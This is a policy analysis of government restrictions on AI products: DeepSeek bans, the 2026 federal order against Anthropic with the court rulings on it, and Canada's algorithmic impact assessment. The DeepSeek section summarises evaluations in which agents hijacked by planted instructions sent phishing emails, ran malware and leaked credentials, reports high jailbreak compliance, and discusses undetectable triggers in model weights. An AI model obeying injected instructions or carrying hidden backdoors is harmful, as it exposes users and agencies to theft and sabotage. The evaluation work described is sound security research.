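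Individual agencies and states issued the first American bans. The Navy and the Department of Commerce banned DeepSeek on government devices, as did several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia. In *CFO Directive 2025-01*, Florida's chief financial officer, Patronis (2025), prohibited employees from using the app or website on the department's devices from February 19. He cited DeepSeek's "privacy vulnerabilities" and concluded that the risks far outweighed any benefit to the department's work. This judgment concerned only the department's own work, but it covered every use of DeepSeek there.

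The central decision came much later. On October 19, 2026, DHS published a notice ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party services that use its model, from their IT systems. The notice also banned agencies from buying them. DHS had issued the underlying order in late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. In a July memo, also made public in October, DHS told agencies to monitor internet traffic for risks from DeepSeek.

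DHS wrote that use of DeepSeek by employees or vendors "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC" (China) and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report that mentions no exceptions to the ban. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) quotes the BBC as reporting that DHS had not specified the threats behind the decision. The risk of data reaching China needs little proof beyond DeepSeek's own privacy policy, but an agency that wanted to run the model on its own servers would have good reason to ask for evidence of possible malware.

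Members of Congress had also proposed bans. In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood announced a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Gottheimer spoke of "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. LexBlog warned contractors that regulators could extend such a ban to them, possibly even for very small purchases. A broader bill, Representative John Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, would keep all AI models from foreign adversaries out of federal systems. It had still not passed when Moolenaar welcomed the DHS order (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026), so the ban on civilian agencies comes from DHS and not from either bill.

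### Australia's direction

Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems and devices on February 4, 2025, about two weeks after R1 appeared. The head of the Department of Home Affairs, Stephanie Foster, made the decision on advice from national security and intelligence agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Foster cited DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data in ways that conflict with Australian law. Departments had to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and prevent anyone from installing them again. The direction covered bodies as different as the Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology, according to HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* (2025).

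Two Australian states followed with rules that had clearer exemptions. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* exclude from "DeepSeek products" an open model that an agency runs on a government system, provided that the entire codebase is open to inspection and the agency has suitable protections. According to Reuters, the American order has no such limit, since it covers any outside service that uses the model.

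### TikTok as the precedent for exceptions

Governments had recently written exceptions into their restrictions on TikTok, another Chinese product. In December 2022 Congress banned the video app from federal devices but allowed exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies that used an exception had to document how they would reduce the risk. Australia's exceptions for DeepSeek are narrower than those in its April 2023 TikTok restrictions, which let each agency's chief security officer approve use of the app for any "legitimate business reason".

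| Ban | Who handles exceptions | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, US federal devices | Agencies, under OMB's standards | Law enforcement, national security, security research |
| TikTok, Australian government | The agency's chief security officer | Any legitimate business reason |
| DeepSeek, Australian government | The agency must seek an exemption | National security and regulatory functions, including law enforcement |
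| DeepSeek, South Australia | The agency applies through the state's Office of the Chief Information Officer | The same, for a limited time |
| DeepSeek, Victoria | The head of the public body or a delegate | Law enforcement and regulatory functions |

Victoria sets detailed conditions for using an exception. Staff must use DeepSeek on a separate device with no access to official information, enter only public information, sign in with a generic email address, and delete the product when they no longer need it. These conditions directly address data transfer, so it is hard to see why only investigators and regulators should qualify for an exception. A health department analyst who wants to compare chatbots on public data would pose no greater risk under the same conditions.

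A Victorian agency head may also depart from the guideline altogether by giving written reasons to the head of the premier's department. The agency head must explain a decision to use a banned product, whereas under FedRAMP an official must explain a refusal to rely on an approved security review. The Victorian requirement makes careless exceptions less likely but leaves the final decision with someone who knows how the product will be used.

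### One model in three deployments

The name "DeepSeek" covers several arrangements with different risks. An employee in a benefits office could open the DeepSeek app and paste in a claimant's file. The office's own software could send the file to the model on a server in China. Or the department could download the model's weights and run it on its own machines.

| Risk | DeepSeek app | Model on a server in China | Weights on government machines |
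|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the country | Yes, in normal use | Yes, in normal use | Not in normal use |
| Flaws in the supplier's app or servers | Both | Servers | Neither, but the agency must secure its own |
| Hidden instructions take over the model | Yes, if it reads outside material | Yes, if it reads outside material | Yes, if it reads outside material |
| Politically biased answers | Yes, from the model and any filters the supplier adds | Yes, from the model and any filters the supplier adds | Yes, from the model |
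| The model changes without the agency's consent | Yes | Yes | No |

Running the weights locally removes the risk that most governments gave as their main reason for a ban, but not the risks that come from the model's training. The best public evidence on the training risks comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025.

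CAISI tested the models as agents that carry out tasks such as reading email and using files, and planted malicious instructions in the material they were given. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. An attacker who hijacked an agent with internet access could therefore still extract data from a government's own machines. The risk is greatest where outsiders can upload documents, as they might in the benefits office. Any agency could reduce it by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

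CAISI also found that the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This weakness matters more for a service open to the public than for one that a few vetted employees use.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the bias appears to be in the weights rather than added by the online service, so local hosting would not remove it. How much the bias matters depends on the subject and the language. In a later test of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. DeepSeek's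 R1-0528 agreed with about as many in Chinese. The bias is a much greater risk for an analyst who summarizes Chinese news for diplomats than for an office that drafts English press releases about job training.

These results may not apply to the DeepSeek app, which was the target of the early bans. In its 2026 work, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, and it warns that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially on security. The evidence is therefore strongest for local use. The early bans also came months before the evaluation, so they can't have been based on it.

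The second is that the models change quickly. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated it was about eight months behind the best models. It was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive in 2025. The published findings on V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not hijacking or political bias. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model, which is also Chinese and free to download. It withstood more of CAISI's custom attacks than other open models did, but fewer than closed American models. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its risk of being hijacked.

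Inspection can't rule out every risk in downloaded weights. Australian states require an open codebase, and a reviewer who reads the code might find malware. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to find out whether a certain phrase in a prompt will make the model misbehave. Testing would reveal this only if the tester happened to try that phrase.

### What a ban does well

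Foster's direction reached every Australian department on the same day, whereas American agencies had taken from March 2023 until at least June to react to ChatGPT. Even a few weeks' delay matters because an agency keeps exposing data in the meantime, and information sent to a foreign server can't be recalled. But a central body can also be slow. DHS issued its order 18 months after R1 came out, long after the Navy and several states had made their own decisions.

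A central body may also know things that agencies don't. The Bureau of Meteorology has no intelligence service to advise it on what a foreign state can demand from a company. Justin Bassi, head of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, pointed to Chinese laws that compel companies to share data with the intelligence services, according to Senator Paterson's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*. He therefore questioned a minister's description of the ban as "country agnostic". The legal risk is the same for every agency that sends data to DeepSeek, so one assessment is enough.

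Some risks also become visible only when agencies are considered together. DHS warned that use of DeepSeek could produce "actionable intelligence" on agencies and individuals. One office's questions about a procurement rule reveal almost nothing, but the questions of 20 offices over a year might show what the government plans to buy and which officials are involved. Each office could correctly judge its own use harmless even though the combined questions put the government at risk. In Oates's theorem, this kind of spillover weakens the case for local decisions.

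A short rule is also easy to follow. An employee who knows that DeepSeek is banned does not have to work out whether a document is sensitive. Most offices lose little from the ban because they can use other chatbots that do the same work. They had fewer alternatives in 2023, when blocking ChatGPT and similar sites removed nearly all the available chatbots.

### What a ban costs

The DHS order is hard to apply because companies can build DeepSeek's model into their own products without naming it. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes these third-party versions as a major tracking problem. Capital Brief's *Australia's DeepSeek ban 'challenging to enforce' due to open source code* raised the same difficulty in 2025. An agency can block a website in minutes, but it has to rely on suppliers' disclosures to find a model inside their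 software.

The order also covers more than its main reason justifies. An American company that hosts the weights on American servers doesn't send prompts to China in normal use, yet agencies must remove its service too. DHS could cite hijacking and possible malware in defense of this. But those risks come from the model itself, and CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 suggest that testing each model would separate weak models from strong ones better than a rule based on nationality. Moolenaar's bill would go further in the wrong direction by banning weak and strong models alike. The bill would still be right to ban services that send data to an adversary's servers.

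Product bans on government devices don't cover private ones. Udinmwen notes that personal use of DeepSeek remains unaffected in the United States. In Australia, according to DIGIT, it was still the top-ranked app in Apple's store after the government ban. The ranking shows how easily officials could have used the app for work, but it doesn't show that they did, because it reflects the whole public. South Australia responded by requiring agencies that let staff work on their own devices to formally assess the risk from DeepSeek.

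A ban reduces total data exposure only if s × r is less than one, where s is the share of the banned use that moves to private phones and r is the amount of data exposed there relative to the same use on a work device. If a fifth of the use moves to private phones, for example, the ban fails if that use exposes more than five times as much data as it would on a work device. For the DeepSeek app, r is probably close to one, because the data goes to China from either device, so the ban almost certainly helps. For a business chatbot with a contract that protects the agency's data, r could be far higher, and a ban might increase exposure. Offering staff an approved alternative, as Agriculture proposed in a 2023 memo, lowers s.

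The evidence that bans have prevented research is mostly indirect. CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek only because it could download and run the weights, and it is part of the Department of Commerce, which had banned DeepSeek on its devices. A ban that covered all IT systems, with no exception for research, would stop the government from learning whether the ban was still justified. Congress included a research exception in its TikTok ban. Australia's exceptions for DeepSeek do not mention research. The two states that exclude locally run models from their bans leave room for it.

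Bans also tend to outlast their reasons unless someone is required to review them. The main objection to ChatGPT in 2023 was that it collected employees' data under consumer terms, which OpenAI could fix with a product for organizations. DeepSeek cannot exempt itself from Chinese law, so there is less reason to expect its app to become acceptable. When a vendor can fix the problem, officials should state the conditions under which the ban will end. When it can't, the ban can last longer, but officials should still review the parts that depend on how a particular model behaves.

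Governments can share what a central body knows without banning anything. NIST says it has an agreement with GSA under which CAISI will support the testing of models for USAi, the platform where agencies try out AI tools. Australia combined the two approaches in October 2025. Foster's later direction requires departments to remove anything on a central list of banned products, whose publicly known entries included TikTok, DeepSeek and the Russian security company Kaspersky. It also sets up a service for departments to share their risk assessments of other products, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. Each department decides whether to take part and need only have a policy to "consider" sharing. A department that has done a thorough assessment gains little by sharing it, so the list of banned products may well grow faster than the collection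 of assessments.

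## The 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, after a dispute over how the military could use them. Governments banned DeepSeek for a different reason: they feared what a foreign state might do with their data. Since the order, one federal court has found the government's actions against Anthropic to be unlawful retaliation, and another has upheld Claude's exclusion from the military's systems.

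### Claude's approvals in 2025

Federal agencies had examined Claude several times before the order to stop using it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA authorized Claude at FedRAMP's high level and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. In July the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. In August GSA arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

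FedRAMP approval covers security, but a secure model can still refuse tasks. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers later cited the incident as a reason to distrust the company.

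The Pentagon mostly used a separate set of models called Claude Gov, under looser rules. Anthropic let the Pentagon use them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things. The rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

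### The dispute over two uses

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address.

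Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations. In January 2026, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Each side claimed the right to judge a use case. Anthropic knew how its models fail, and the Pentagon knew its missions and legal duties. Under agency-level assessment, the agency normally makes the final decision about its own uses, and a supplier's prohibition limits that discretion. But the prohibition covered only two uses, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon could have bought another model for those two uses and kept Claude for the rest, or dropped Claude altogether. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

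Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it, or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

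### The President's order and the Pentagon's designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump posted on Truth Social that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. He did not cite a statute or identify a flaw in Claude in the post.

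A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting.

The written justification came afterwards, on Monday, March 2, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that an opaque model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also counted Anthropic's behavior in the negotiations and its statements to the press as part of the risk. On March 3 Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I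 think we are very close here."

### How agencies responded

Many agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi platform and announced that it "stands with the President". OPM immediately blocked Claude. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced an end to all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", with the reason given as "[p]er POTUS", meaning the President.

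Other agencies followed over the next few days. The Treasury ended all use, and DHS leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access "until further guidance". On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was now strictly prohibited.

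Lin's account of the record doesn't mention any of these civilian agencies assessing the risk of its own use of Claude. The closest example is a March 2 instruction telling employees at the Department of Health and Human Services to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. That would have helped the department judge how hard it would be to remove Claude, but not the risk of keeping it. According to Lin, the government's entire rationale is in Michael's memo, which concerns the military.

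The agencies all acted in the same week and cited the order in their messages, so it is unlikely that each made its own choice. The order had left them nothing to assess. Government lawyers described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. They were partly right, because an agency may drop a chatbot without writing a risk assessment, and OMB's safeguards apply to agencies that use high-impact AI, not to those that stop using it.

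The order also applied a military objection to unrelated work. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous weapons doesn't affect an agency that regulates mortgage companies. A labor department would have had to stop its press and benefits offices from using Claude, although neither wanted to do anything Anthropic prohibited. Of the civilian agencies, DHS had perhaps the best reason to care about the limit on surveillance, but Lin doesn't suggest that anyone there considered whether the limit affected the department's work.

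Companies that work for the government reacted too. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts.

### Three legal ways to exclude a supplier

Congress has given officials at least three ways to exclude a technology supplier as a supply chain risk. Two are agency-level decisions, and the third can cover the whole government.

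| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclusion order under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency | The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence |
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | That agency's own information technology | Civilian, defense or intelligence agencies, depending on who signs |
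| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" | "Any person" |
| When the supplier can respond | The statute requires no advance notice | Before the decision, unless national security makes it urgent | Before the order |

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized computer industry left the military open to attack through its suppliers. It covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces and weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Congressional committees must receive an explanation of which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why it rejected them.

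Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency head bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists the required findings, including the same two as in section 3252. In an urgent case, the agency may act first but must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable.

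The 2018 law also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, which can recommend an exclusion order. Its recommendation must also discuss less intrusive measures. If the three officials in the table all sign orders, the exclusion covers the whole government, and they must review it at least once a year.

The requirement to consider less intrusive measures is the part of these laws that comes closest to making officials examine how an agency uses a product. An official who takes it seriously has to explain why it would not be enough to bar the product from a few sensitive tasks, test each new version, or let the contract expire.

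Trump's order used none of these routes, although the government had a lawful procedure for a central ban, with written reasons and a yearly review. Hegseth's two findings could exclude Anthropic only from the Pentagon's systems, and Lin's ruling mentions neither a recommendation from the council nor an exclusion order.

### The California ruling: retaliation

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Judge Lin heard the case against Trump's order, Hegseth's post, the section 3252 designation and the agencies that had complied. Lin temporarily blocked all of these actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

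On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found evidence of this in what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and Lin found that it had failed to show this. The two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic clearances and contracts. Government lawyers had also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever contract it signed, so signing would not have prevented the government's actions.

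Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the company's reply before acting. Michael's main fear was mistaken, and a reply could have corrected it. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot change it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it.

Government lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. They offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such tampering. Tests can't rule out a hidden trigger in any model, but by Lin's account the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque models, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of the company.

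The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read "adversary" and the words around it as covering covert sabotage, and a supplier that bargains openly over a contract has not threatened that. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any, and neither did six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote the assessment while negotiating with the company. He told the court that reorganizations in 2025 had given the job to his office, but the rule had not changed.

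Lin concluded that the Pentagon had probably written its reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already announced. Government lawyers admitted that the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis.

### Eight agencies and a claim that failed

A separate law, 5 U.S.C. 558, bars agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. Anthropic had sued 17 civilian bodies besides the Pentagon, and Lin sorted them by what they had done.

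| What the record showed | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A final order to stop using Anthropic's products | Treasury, State, DHS, Energy, GSA, OPM, FHFA, Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Interim steps only | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA |
| No evidence of action | Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President |

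Lin held that the first eight agencies violated section 558 because they carried out an unlawful order. The next five did not violate it, though Lin ruled against them on free speech and due process grounds. An agency that only suspended Claude while it waited for guidance therefore fared slightly better than one that announced a permanent end to its use. But an official who simply follows the President's instruction has no protection if it turns out to be unconstitutional.

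Anthropic lost entirely on its claim that the President had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using a company's technology. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown this, because it had cited the relevant statutes and Congress's control of spending only in passing. Lin ruled against the order because of its motive and the lack of notice. Lin did not decide that a president needs a statute to ban a product from the whole government, and a future order with a neutral reason and proper notice would be harder to challenge.

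Lin permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the order and set aside the section 3252 designation. Agencies can still stop using Claude for lawful reasons, and no one is required to buy it.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling: a refused contract term

The D.C. Circuit considered the narrower question of whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own systems under section 4713. In April, the judges declined to suspend the exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, they upheld the exclusion two to one.

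Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas and Rao had pressed this point at the hearing in May, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

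The majority rejected the free speech claim because of the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic had finally refused the contract term. Katsas conceded that rhetoric like Hegseth's is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an action is lawful, but noted that Hegseth's post also directly addressed the refusal.

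On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object. In an urgent case, Section 4713 allows the exclusion to come before the notice and the chance to object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She believed that the statute did not authorize the exclusion and that the court therefore did not need to decide the free speech claim. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, she had sharply criticized the designation at the May hearing, where the judges also asked whether the Pentagon had less intrusive ways to end the relationship.

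### Where the courts disagree

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Lin interpreted a statute about what "an adversary" might do, while the D.C. Circuit interpreted one about what "any person" might do, which is easier to apply to an American supplier with no hostile aims. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing only the Pentagon's decision about its own systems, so it did not have to defend ordering the Treasury or the housing regulator to stop using Anthropic's products.

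The judges also considered different dangers. Lin looked for a way that Anthropic could secretly sabotage a model and found none. The D.C. Circuit was concerned about refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which require neither secrecy nor remote access. A refusal in combat is a problem for a commander even if the supplier meant no harm. But the Pentagon can look for refusals before it relies on a model, and the best-documented refusals, at the CDC, came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

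The hardest legal question is whether an openly declared limit is a supply chain risk. Section 4713 defines the term as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt it or spy on its users. The majority gives weight to the breadth of "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". On a narrower reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously" show what kind of conduct Congress had in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. The narrower reading seems better, because other companies' models also refuse some requests, so the broader definition would cover nearly every AI supplier and do little to limit an agency head's choice.

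CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might get them excluded.

The courts do conflict on free speech and due process, since they drew opposite conclusions from largely the same facts. The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the contract term or to his criticism of the Pentagon, because he made both in the same public statement the day before it acted. The scope of the government's response is better evidence of motive. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the State Department had to or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Lin gave great weight to this broader response,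 whereas the D.C. Circuit was considering only the part that a contract dispute explains well.

The courts also differed on urgency. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could reply, and noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice after the fact. A few days' notice seems unlikely to have endangered operations that were going to use Claude for up to six more months.

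### What the rulings mean for central and agency decisions

After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an agency head who makes the written findings required by section 4713 can exclude an AI supplier from the agency's own systems, and judges will defer heavily on questions of national security. An agency-level decision like this can still be a blanket ban within the agency. The Pentagon employs millions of people, and its exclusion covered clerks who summarize reports as well as units that choose targets. Neither the statute nor the court required the Pentagon to assess each use separately.

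A civilian agency can't simply rely on the Pentagon's finding. Its head would have to explain why Claude threatened that agency's own systems, and a contract dispute about autonomous weapons would be little evidence of that. The agency could also choose another product through ordinary procurement, without accusing Anthropic of anything.

The rulings leave more open about central bans. Lin's judgment prevents agencies from carrying out this order, but Lin did not hold that a central ban needs the council's procedure. Neither court decided whether the President may order a government-wide ban without using a statute, or whether Claude is reliable enough for any particular job, whether in the military or in a benefits office. An agency's own assessment would have addressed the question of reliability.

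The case also shows that central decisions have the advantage of being easier to challenge in court, whether or not they are correct. All the agencies had acted on one order, so a single lawsuit could stop it, and Lin did so after 27 days. If 17 agencies had each written its own finding under section 4713, Anthropic would have had to challenge 17 different sets of reasons. Each finding would have needed evidence, however, and some agencies would probably have found none.

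### Since September

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, quotes Anthropic's claim in the petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues in the petition that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

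The court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that it will, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the split between the two courts gives the full court another reason to take this one. The Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 stands until the full court acts.

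In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction in April, and the appeals court put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, dated October 19, lists the case as still open. It mentions no appeal against the August judgment, but the government probably still had about a week to file one.

Some agencies had returned to Anthropic long before the final rulings. In April the company announced a project to use a new model, Mythos, to defend software against attack, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports Lin cites, OMB was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had excluded the company the month before.

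Lin took this as evidence that officials never really believed Anthropic was a saboteur. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that they thought Anthropic was unsuitable for some military work but very useful for finding software flaws. Officials could have reached that conclusion in February by assessing each use separately, without removing Claude from the Treasury.

Lin's judgment allows civilian agencies to resume using Claude but doesn't restore their access. GSA would have to put the models back on USAi, and any agency that had removed them would have to decide that it still wanted them and that the security authorization was still valid.

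## Canada's impact assessment: central questions, departmental answers

Trump's order against Anthropic left agencies nothing to judge for themselves. Canada's federal government leaves most of the judgment to its departments, but makes them all answer the same questions and sets how much each answer counts. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees management of the public service, and its secretariat write the rules. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it lets an automated system make or support decisions about people or businesses. The government launched the directive in 2019 and last amended it in June 2025.

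### Which systems the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five tests. The directive covers a system if

- one of about 97 federal departments uses it;
- the department developed or bought it after April 1, 2020, or has significantly changed it since;
- it plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests;
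- it replaces or assists human judgment;
- it is in use on real cases, including in a pilot.

These tests cover even a tool that only summarizes a client's file for the officer who decides, whereas the American high-impact label applies only when the output is a principal basis for the decision. The guide also lists résumé screening as covered and doesn't limit the directive to AI. A Canadian benefits office would therefore have to assess its chatbot, but a press office using the same chatbot to draft releases would not.

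The directive exempts some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces, and all national security systems. It also excludes systems that only automate a calculation or apply a clear legal rule, an exclusion that officials could misapply. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials believed the law allowed income averaging. Under Canada's directive, officials with the same belief might have called the formula an exempt calculation. Read correctly, the directive would have covered the formula, because it replaced inquiries that staff used to make.

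Each department applies the five tests itself. The guide suggests that departments ask their own lawyers whether a decision is administrative, and the secretariat offers advice, but the guide does not tell departments to publish a conclusion that a system is out of scope. A department that accepts that a system is covered but wants to skip a requirement has to take its case to a central review board, which is much more trouble than deciding that the directive doesn't apply.

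### Who answers and who approves

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, which Human Services failed to do with Robodebt. The secretariat also recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and system design. The department then publishes the final results in English and French on the government's open data website. It must review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

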